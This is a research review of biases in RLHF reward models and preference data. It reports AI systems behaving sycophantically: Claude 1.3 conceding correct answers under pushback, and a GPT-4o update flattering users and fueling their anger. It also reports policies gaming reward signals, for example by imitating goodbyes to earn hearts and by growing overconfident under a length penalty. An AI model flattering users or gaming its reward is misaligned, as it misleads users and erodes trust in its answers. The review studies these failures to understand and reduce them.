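Only some of the labels in the collection came from people, although the study calls the labels human. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which describes the collection, lists 7,221 pairs from the human-labeled HelpSteer2 dataset alongside four Magpie datasets generated entirely by language models. Some of the preference for lists and jargon may therefore have come from other models.

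### How much of the disagreement is real?

With 100 pairs per feature, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The human votes were also noisy. The agreement rates in the paper's appendix imply that all three people agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs that had a majority. On such pairs, three people choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time, or 14% if they also picked "tie" a third of the time. For these two features, the overall rates in the table are therefore more reliable than the pair-by-pair disagreement.

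Skew can also make an accurate reward model look biased. Suppose that, in every pair, each person has a 65.5% chance of preferring the structured response. A perfect Bradley-Terry model scores that response 0.64 higher, so it always ranks the structured response first. A majority of three people would choose it 72.5% of the time. The model's skew would be far above people's, and its miscalibration would be 27.5%, even though its predicted probabilities were correct. But this effect can't explain the results for length, where people and reward models lean in opposite directions.

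Formatting may partly explain the vagueness result. In the one example the paper prints, the vague answer is a series of short labeled points and the specific answer is in paragraphs. Reward models that favor structured text could score the vague answer higher for that reason. Since all four models share one training collection, the study's results may reflect that collection more than reward models in general.

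### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference in skew between models and people fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

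Miscalibration clearly fell only for jargon, by 17 points, and vagueness, by 23. It fell by 3 points for length, which could easily be due to chance. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. These increases are also within the margin of error, but the researchers interpret them as overcorrection, because the models had not favored either feature more than people did.

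This method risks overcorrecting because the feature is always in the worse response, so training on the new pairs lowers the feature's weight without limiting how far it falls. To counteract this for structure and jargon, the researchers mixed in 250 ordinary examples. GPT-4o added the features to both the training and test pairs using the same instructions, so the models may partly have learned to recognize its rewrites.

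### Reward models that dislike length

People's preference for length can be slight. Oprea and Bâra (2026) found in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that chosen responses in HH-RLHF are on average only 16 characters, or about three words, longer than rejected ones. Some reward for length is justified because longer answers often contain more information, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out. That paper also cites evidence that, without any correction for length, the reward rises little beyond about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

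Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming less correct. For each problem, they collected a wrong answer (about 184 words), a correct answer (about 171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 477 words). A reward model without length bias should rank the padded and unpadded correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

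None of the five did. An older model based on DeBERTa could not tell correct answers from wrong ones when they were of similar length, but it usually picked the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models instead sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. A small penalty for padding would match the preferences of the crowdworkers in the earlier study, but it becomes a problem when it outweighs correctness.

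They also found that all five models preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong answers. When the researchers added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Movva and colleagues found a similar preference against uncertainty in the HH-RLHF labels. This preference is reasonable when the answer is right, but it also rewards a model for sounding sure when it is wrong.

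### AI judges as annotators

When developers use an AI judge to label preference pairs, its biases become part of the data. Developers use AI judges mainly because they are cheaper than human labelers. The GPT-4o labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, while even a small contract for human data can cost $500,000. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF use no human data at all, only AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

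AI judges' accuracy depends on the type of question. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 67.7% on a benchmark of real human preferences. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, although on different data. On JudgeBench, which has hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, GPT-4o scored 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8% on the same benchmark with little reasoning and 86.2% with a lot. More reasoning can therefore improve a judge's accuracy on questions with right answers, but it is less clear that it would bring the judge closer to people's tastes. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably do better.

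An AI judge may also prefer text that resembles its own. Researchers had already found this preference in language models used as judges, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a slight one in reward models. Reward models ranked responses from the model they were built on, or from related models, higher than other reward models did, even when the reward models were trained on the same data.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models are sensitive to style more broadly. For 4,800 responses, they measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under nine others, and compared this with its reward. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, and its sign varied. Collectors therefore risk getting labels that favor one model family's style if their AI judge belongs to the same family as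 a model that wrote some of the responses.

### Doubtful labels in open datasets

*When Data is the Algorithm* checks the labels in five public datasets against the scores of a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the preferred response scored higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. These four include UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the responses, and HelpSteer, where the labels came from average human ratings. The fifth, a dataset of code, had fewer mismatches, perhaps because syntax errors are easy to spot. In HelpSteer, most score differences were close to zero, and the researchers suggest that the two responses in many of its pairs are nearly identical.

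When the score and the label disagree, the score may be the one that is wrong. Agreement of 70 to 80% is about what we would expect from a good reward model on noisy labels. A second reward model gave similar results, but it could share the first one's biases.

The researchers then used the scores to build a new dataset. They kept pairs with well-written prompts in which the reward model agreed with the label and gave the preferred response a fairly high score. For one Llama model, DPO on these 170,000 pairs gave an average of 54.2 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0 for the much larger Tülu 3 preference dataset. Adding 20,000 more pairs, mostly in mathematics and coding, raised the average to 56.0. Filtering made the dataset smaller without lowering the average score, but most of the gain came from changing the mix of tasks. Filtering by reward also passes the reward model's biases on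 to the new dataset, and these benchmarks would mostly not show whether the trained model had begun to use lists more often.

### Using people to guide AI labels

Collectors can also combine people and AI judges. People can label only the pairs that are difficult for an AI judge. Liu and colleagues instead used a small set of human labels to find the kinds of data on which their reward model was weak, then had AI judges label more data of those kinds.

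The researchers began with pairs that people had labeled carefully and checked which ones the reward model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. For each error, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from a pool of public data. AI judges then labeled the new pairs, with similar human-labeled examples in their prompts. After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million pairs. They then applied the method to tens of millions more without further human labels. They kept most pairs whose existing label matched the reward model's prediction and sent the rest to the AI judges. They also checked pairs with a second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels. This process left 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

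To see which parts mattered, they repeated the first round in different ways. Adding data filtered by AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while adding data filtered by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labeled examples gave results 0.9 points better than AI judging without them.

Human labels helped most when annotators checked facts and had AI help. In another experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes about the task and what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants. The same annotators labeled a different subset of the data under each procedure, and the subsets alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, so unaided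 people may have been no better than the AI judges.

As with other automatic filters, if the reward model and the original label share a bias, the pair passes this check and nobody looks at it again.

### How much comes from the pretrained model?

A reward model usually starts out as a pretrained language model, so some of its biases may come from pretraining rather than from the preference data. Researchers can separate the two influences by changing either the pretrained model or the preference data and keeping the other fixed.

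Changing the data can make a large difference. Two of Skywork's reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B, the older one trained on the collection of about 80,000 pairs and the newer one on the 26 million. Liu and colleagues report both models' scores on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can recognize the better response regardless of style. In the hardest condition, where the worse response has the more elaborate formatting, the older model was right 49.3% of the time and the newer one 86.5%. The older model is one of the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, so their results may not apply to its successors.

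*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from several base models on the same Reddit comparisons, then added phrases such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of otherwise identical responses. Before training, the base models had different biases. Flan-T5-Large favored "white" over "Hispanic", for instance, while Falcon-7B favored the reverse. After training, nearly all of them scored "I am a woman" above both "I am a man" and no phrase at all. The reward model based on Llama 2 7B scored it above no phrase in 98.8% of cases. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF instead tended to favor responses with no added phrase. This is good evidence that the bias came from the data, although the researchers had to test the base models differently from the trained ones.

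Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a longer-lasting bias. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score possible one-word answers. Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favored words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, even before any post-training.

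They then trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the difference between the two shrank early in training, leveled off about a third of the way through, and never disappeared. With another dataset, about 100,000 pairs removed most of it, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A Llama and a Gemma reward model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also still differed, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's language abilities.

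The two studies may disagree because they measured different kinds of preference. Reddit users often mention who they are when they give advice, so the comparisons could contain information about how readers react to those details. But few preference pairs compare love with freedom. When the data contains little information about a preference, the reward model has to extrapolate from what it learned in pretraining. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and one-word answers are very different from ordinary conversation.

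The base model also matters for more practical qualities. Fein and colleagues compared two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, that shared Skywork's newer training pipeline. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model could answer correctly, the Llama model favored the wrong answer 31% of the time and the Qwen model 24%. However, the Llama model was better at preferring confident statements when the answer was right. Its correlation between stated confidence and correctness was 0.35, compared with 0.18 for the Qwen model.

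## Does human feedback teach models to flatter?

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges favored sycophantic responses, but people chose them only about half the time. This doesn't fit well with the most familiar claim about preference data, that people reward flattery and models learn it from them.

### Where the claim comes from

The best-known support for the claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first showed that five AI assistants of the time often gave in to users. For example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" All five had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the HH-RLHF preference data.

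GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of that dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. This simple model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

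Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response was preferred, although it did not rank first in every version of the analysis. But every effect was small. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreeing with the user raised an even chance to about 56% at most. Truthful responses were also preferred more often.

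The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, they had a model write two replies to a user who believed it, one that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the user and explained why. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. For the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts. However, the crowdworkers were judging somebody else's mistake, and people may like a correction less when the mistake is their own.

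### Was the agreement warranted?

Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), researchers at Meta therefore used an AI grader that labels how well supported each of the user's claims is, then rates the response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). They applied it to conversations in three datasets where the user had made at least one claim. In the table, the gap is the first row minus the third.

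| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response is more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both are equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response is less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

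The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They think this counts against the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. The main exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favored the more agreeable response to invalid moral claims.

The many ties make the preference look weaker than it is. When the responses differed in agreeableness, annotators chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The grader also flags responses that agree when they should not. When it flagged only one response in a pair, annotators chose that response 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are close to the 56% from the regression by Sharma and colleagues, although, unlike the regression,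 they do not control for other features. The two studies therefore differ more in how they describe the effect than in the size they report.

Annotators reacted more strongly to the opposite fault, challenging a user who is right. When only one response did this, they chose it 41% of the time in HH-RLHF and 26% in Chatbot Arena. That preference is reasonable, but it could still teach a reward model to flatter. If the model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, it learns from these pairs to score disagreement lower, even when the user is wrong. The Meta researchers raise a similar concern about datasets with many valid claims.

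### Who was asked, and who graded

The researchers attribute the differences between datasets partly to who gave the feedback and how it was collected. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of users. Visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on answers to their own questions, and may have just picked the ones they liked. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of values, and taking part in such a study may have made them more careful about what they endorsed.

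This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the responses. A single model wrote all of Community Alignment's responses, and 70% of its pairs were tied, so annotators had fewer chances to show a preference. Results also vary within Community Alignment. Among US annotators, the gap on false factual claims was +10.1, though this comes from only about 125 choices. The researchers reported a gap for any group of more than 100 pairs, and near that size the margin of error is roughly 13 points, so the −2.3 for invalid moral claims may be indistinguishable from zero.

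The AI grader is another source of uncertainty. On 299 test responses, it matched the majority of three human annotators 92% of the time, and in all 24 disagreements it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not. The three annotators were co-authors of the study and had discussed their disagreements before settling on labels. On the preference data itself, the researchers compared three AI graders. Any two of them gave the same verdict on which response was more agreeable, or that neither was, in only 54 to 61% of response pairs. All three found a positive overall gap in every dataset, so that result is fairly secure, but the results for particular kinds of claims are less so. Random grading errors also tend to shrink a gap, so the true preference for agreement may be somewhat stronger than the table shows.

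### Rubrics and user profiles

The same study looked for sources of sycophancy other than human choices. Many developers have an AI judge score responses against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. The researchers had Claude write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Claude's instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

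They then used each rubric to train Llama 3.2 3B, and trained a second copy with a rubric that favored the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values, a difference of 2.95 points. The difference was 0.34 points after 10 steps and was still growing at the end. Compared with a neutral rubric, emphasizing the values added about 2 points. The researchers had chosen values likely to cause this problem. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can encourage sycophancy, but it didn't measure how often this happens in practice.

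Placing a short profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, without any training. Across 14 models, it raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, and their profiles probably expressed their views more clearly than a real user's history would.

### How a small tilt can grow

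A preference of 56 to 44 is slight, but training can magnify it, as in the earlier example of the unwanted phrase. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens.

Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the reference policy's probability of agreeing. The best policy under RLHF reweights each response by exp(reward / β). Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward / β) over the agreeing responses, and m₀ its average over the corrections, both weighted by how likely the reference policy is to write each response. The new probability of agreeing is

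p × m₁ / [p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀],

which is greater than p exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

In the simplest case, all responses that agree with a false belief get one reward and all corrections get another. If agreeing responses win 56% of comparisons, the reward gap is 0.24. With β at 0.1, a policy that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training would agree with 74% afterward.

Real rewards vary within each group, which can change the direction of the effect. Suppose the reference policy agrees half the time, and every agreeing response has a reward of 1. Of the corrections, 95% have a reward of 0 and 5%, which are unusually good, have a reward of 3.

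| β | m₁ | m₀ | Probability of agreeing after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.22 | 1.04 | 54% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.95 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 21.12 | 26% |

When β is large, the outcome depends on the average reward in each group, which favors agreement. When β is small, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest rewards, which here are a few excellent corrections. The opposite can happen if a few especially charming agreements get the highest rewards.

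This may be one reason Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimized against Claude 2's reward model. They gave the assistant poems that the user had attributed to the wrong poet. Best-of-N selection made the assistant less likely to repeat the user's error, but reinforcement learning made it more likely. The assistant was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't be the only cause.

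### Which labels create the tilt

A reward model can learn how to rank agreeing responses against corrections only from pairs that contain one of each. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, the average reward gap between agreeing responses and corrections equals the average log odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response in these pairs.

When log odds are averaged, a few pairs in which nearly everyone rejects the agreeing response can outweigh many mild preferences for it, even if it wins most comparisons. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in 90% of these pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other 10%, where the agreement is dangerous or absurd. The agreeing response then wins 54% of all comparisons. But the average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so agreeing responses get a slightly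 lower reward on average.

If annotators favor whichever response matches the user's opinion, a reward model can learn to agree with users on both sides of an issue. Balancing the dataset politically doesn't remove this bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might favor agreement: it can seem kinder, or the annotator may share the user's mistaken belief. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, so they conjecture, but did not test, that having the same person do both produces more sycophantic reward models. In the 2023 experiment, the crowdworkers had not written the prompts and mostly preferred corrections. This fits the conjecture, but the responses they saw were also very different from those in HH-RLHF.

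### Testing the condition, and a penalty for agreement

To measure how often real reward models favor agreement, the researchers used factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They scored the responses with three open reward models trained on human comparisons. For roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward.

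They then applied best-of-N selection to another model's ordinary responses. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and fell on the others. This is partly expected, since the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the responses. But the sorting used responses written for that purpose, so the test does show that the reward model's preferences carry over to ordinary responses.

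Style may also have affected the reward models' scores. The researchers did not control for tone or length, and their instructions to support the user could make the agreeing responses sound warmer or more confident. The largest of the three reward models had only about 7 billion parameters. Corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, so these results do not imply that training increases sycophancy overall.

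Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ / β), so the smallest one that stops agreement from increasing is

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the simplest case above, λ is 0.24, which exactly cancels the reward gap. They prove that, of all the policies that agree with the user no more often than the reference policy does, this penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary RLHF policy in KL divergence.

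The proof covers only an ideal policy, and the researchers did not train a model with the penalty. The penalty would also leave in place any sycophancy the reference policy already had. A developer would need a detector that recognizes both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by agreeing in ways it misses. A single penalty for all prompts would take less computation than one per prompt. Shapira and colleagues cite 2024 work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal in this way.

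### Hearts and thumbs

Companies also collect thumbs-up, thumbs-down and emoji ratings from users. Users give these ratings to a single response instead of choosing between a pair, so the ratings also reflect the topic, the user's mood and the point in the conversation.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages from Meta's chatbot would get a heart from the user. About one message in a thousand gets one. They added the reward model's score to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested the resulting models on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

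| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and were more likely to end conversations. In one example, the model replied to a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model had learned to imitate goodbyes. The researchers did not measure whether the models agreed with more false claims, so this is evidence about tone rather than sycophancy in the strict sense.

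*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports the same problem with thumb ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and rarely gave one to a clarifying question. Its developers found that reward models trained on these ratings were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, and now use them only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses.

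Users may also approve of responses that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Claude might, for example, confirm a user's theory that people are persecuting them. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. The study is observational, so other differences between these conversations could account for some of this. A few users sent messages Claude had written and later said in the same conversation that they regretted it. A thumbs-up given when Claude wrote the message would not reflect that regret.

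### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gave more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

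OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. One of the measures in such trials is thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal the update had trained the model to earn. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in such a trial.

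After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. In its first account, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to offer more personalization. More personalization could make models more sycophantic, given what the Meta researchers later found about user profiles. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

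The episode is good evidence that optimizing for users' immediate approval can make a widely used model more sycophantic, but much weaker evidence that human feedback in general does so. Adding thumbs ratings was one of several changes, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI said the main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, but it did not say how much of that signal came from human preferences. Neither account reports results from training the same update without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much of the increase in sycophancy those ratings caused.

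## What happens when a language model is trained on a flawed reward?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preference pairs. This check can miss the behavior that goes wrong, as OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update did, so a reward model that passes it can still train a poor policy.

The held-out pairs contain responses collected beforehand. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that in training, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes in reply to the training prompts. Those responses change during training because whatever scores well becomes more common. Suppose the reward model overrates one unusual kind of response by 1 point, and this kind makes up 0.1% of what the reference policy writes. The mistake hardly affects accuracy, but with β at 0.1 and everything else equal, the best policy would write that kind of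 response about 96% of the time.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of reward differences. Suppose two reward models rank every pair the same way, and so have the same accuracy, but an answer full of jargon beats a plain one by 0.05 points under the first and by 0.5 under the second. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the best policy gives the answer with jargon 62% of the time under the first model and 99% under the second.

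### Overoptimization

If a developer keeps optimizing against an imperfect reward, the score keeps rising after the responses stop improving, and eventually the responses get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's choices, then optimized a policy against the second model. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, its gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies, then stalled or fell.

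Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If the policy stays within a KL divergence K of the reference policy, and the data contains M comparisons, average quality can rise by at most

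s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from K holds even when the best responses are known exactly, because the policy isn't allowed to concentrate on them. The limit from M arises because the theory assumes that comparisons contain no information about responses outside the dataset, so the policy can do no better than choose the best response inside it. M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses, and the best of n random draws from a normal distribution is only about s × √(2 log n) above the average.

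With 10,000 relevant comparisons (pM), moving the policy beyond a KL divergence of about 9.9 cannot raise this ceiling. With a million comparisons, that limit rises to about 14.5, but the ceiling is only 21% higher. Real reward models generalize from one response to another, so these numbers are illustrations rather than recommended settings. But the slow growth also appeared in experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller learned reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula's general shape, fitted to the results, explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

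In these experiments, the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the result, so the learned reward models went wrong only because they were small or had too little data. If annotators favor a spurious feature, a reward model trained on more comparisons will learn that preference more precisely.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. According to a review of the experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth and colleagues), it used ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement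 learning algorithm.

*RewardBench 2* found a larger difference between the two uses. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. Of the 17 reward models tested with PPO, those with poor scores trained worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good ones, provided they suited the policy. This makes sense because PPO responds to the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

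Of the four reward models compared in a 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues, the one that scored highest on the original RewardBench produced the weakest policy. As Lamparth and colleagues note, the policies' average scores differed by only 1.2 points and came from single runs, so this is weak evidence that a higher RewardBench score can lead to a worse policy.

A more direct test is to run the full training and ask people which policy they prefer, but this costs too much to repeat for every reward model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did it once in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using votes from a large crowdsourcing platform. They tested which of 12 cheaper metrics best predicted people's preferences, then built a benchmark around those metrics. Such benchmarks are much more useful for rejecting bad reward models than for choosing among good ones.

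### Correcting one bias can feed another

Developers who notice an unwanted feature often correct the reward for it, for example by subtracting a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can shift the problem to another feature, which they call reward bias substitution. Spurious features tend to correlate with one another, and many also carry some information about quality. When a correction stops one of them from raising the reward, the policy can still raise it through another.

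A correction to the reward can remove all dependence on length in the responses used to check it and still have unexpected effects on the policy. Developers can easily miss these effects because they check the correction on a fixed collection of prompts and responses (the "audit distribution"), while training depends on the responses that the policy itself comes to write (the "policy-induced distribution").

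The researchers constructed an example to prove that no fixed collection is enough. The reward in it is the sum of three features, which we can call length, confidence and true quality, and the correction removes length from the sum. The three features are unrelated in the fixed collection, so the correction looks perfect there. The reward no longer depends on length, and it depends on confidence and quality exactly as before.

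The effect of training depends on how the features are correlated in the policy's own responses, because rewarding length also promotes whatever usually comes with it. Removing the reward for length raises average quality if the policy's longer responses tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better. The change in quality equals minus the correlation between length and quality, divided by β, and the same rule holds for confidence. The last two columns of the table give correlations that produce each outcome.

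| Outcome of the correction | True quality | Other unwanted features | Length and quality | Length and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | Unchanged | −0.5 | 0 |
| Success with a side effect | Rises | Changed | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | Changed | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Overcorrection | Falls | Unchanged | 0.5 | 0 |
| No effect | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 | 0 |

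The reward model, the correction and the fixed collection are the same in all five rows, and only the reference policy differs. Any score that a developer computes from the collection is therefore the same, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in it. Adding more features to the collection doesn't change this. The proof doesn't rule out using a collection of the reference policy's own responses, which a developer can reweight by exp(reward / β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the reference policy rarely writes.

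Comparing the responses of policies trained with and without the correction distinguishes the outcomes. This is almost true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by changes in those responses. The definitions also count any change in another unwanted feature, even a decrease. In the table's substitution example, the policy becomes less confident, which few people would call swapping one bias for another.

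### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues also produced a substitution in real training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The reward was the score from the newer of the two Skywork reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, minus 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in the response. They ran each version four times.

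They then asked the models 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. MMLU, in the table below, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
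| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and a developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have considered it a success. But with the stronger penalty, the models got many more trivia questions wrong while becoming slightly more confident. Their confidence also became less useful for predicting which answers were right, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty did not have these effects.

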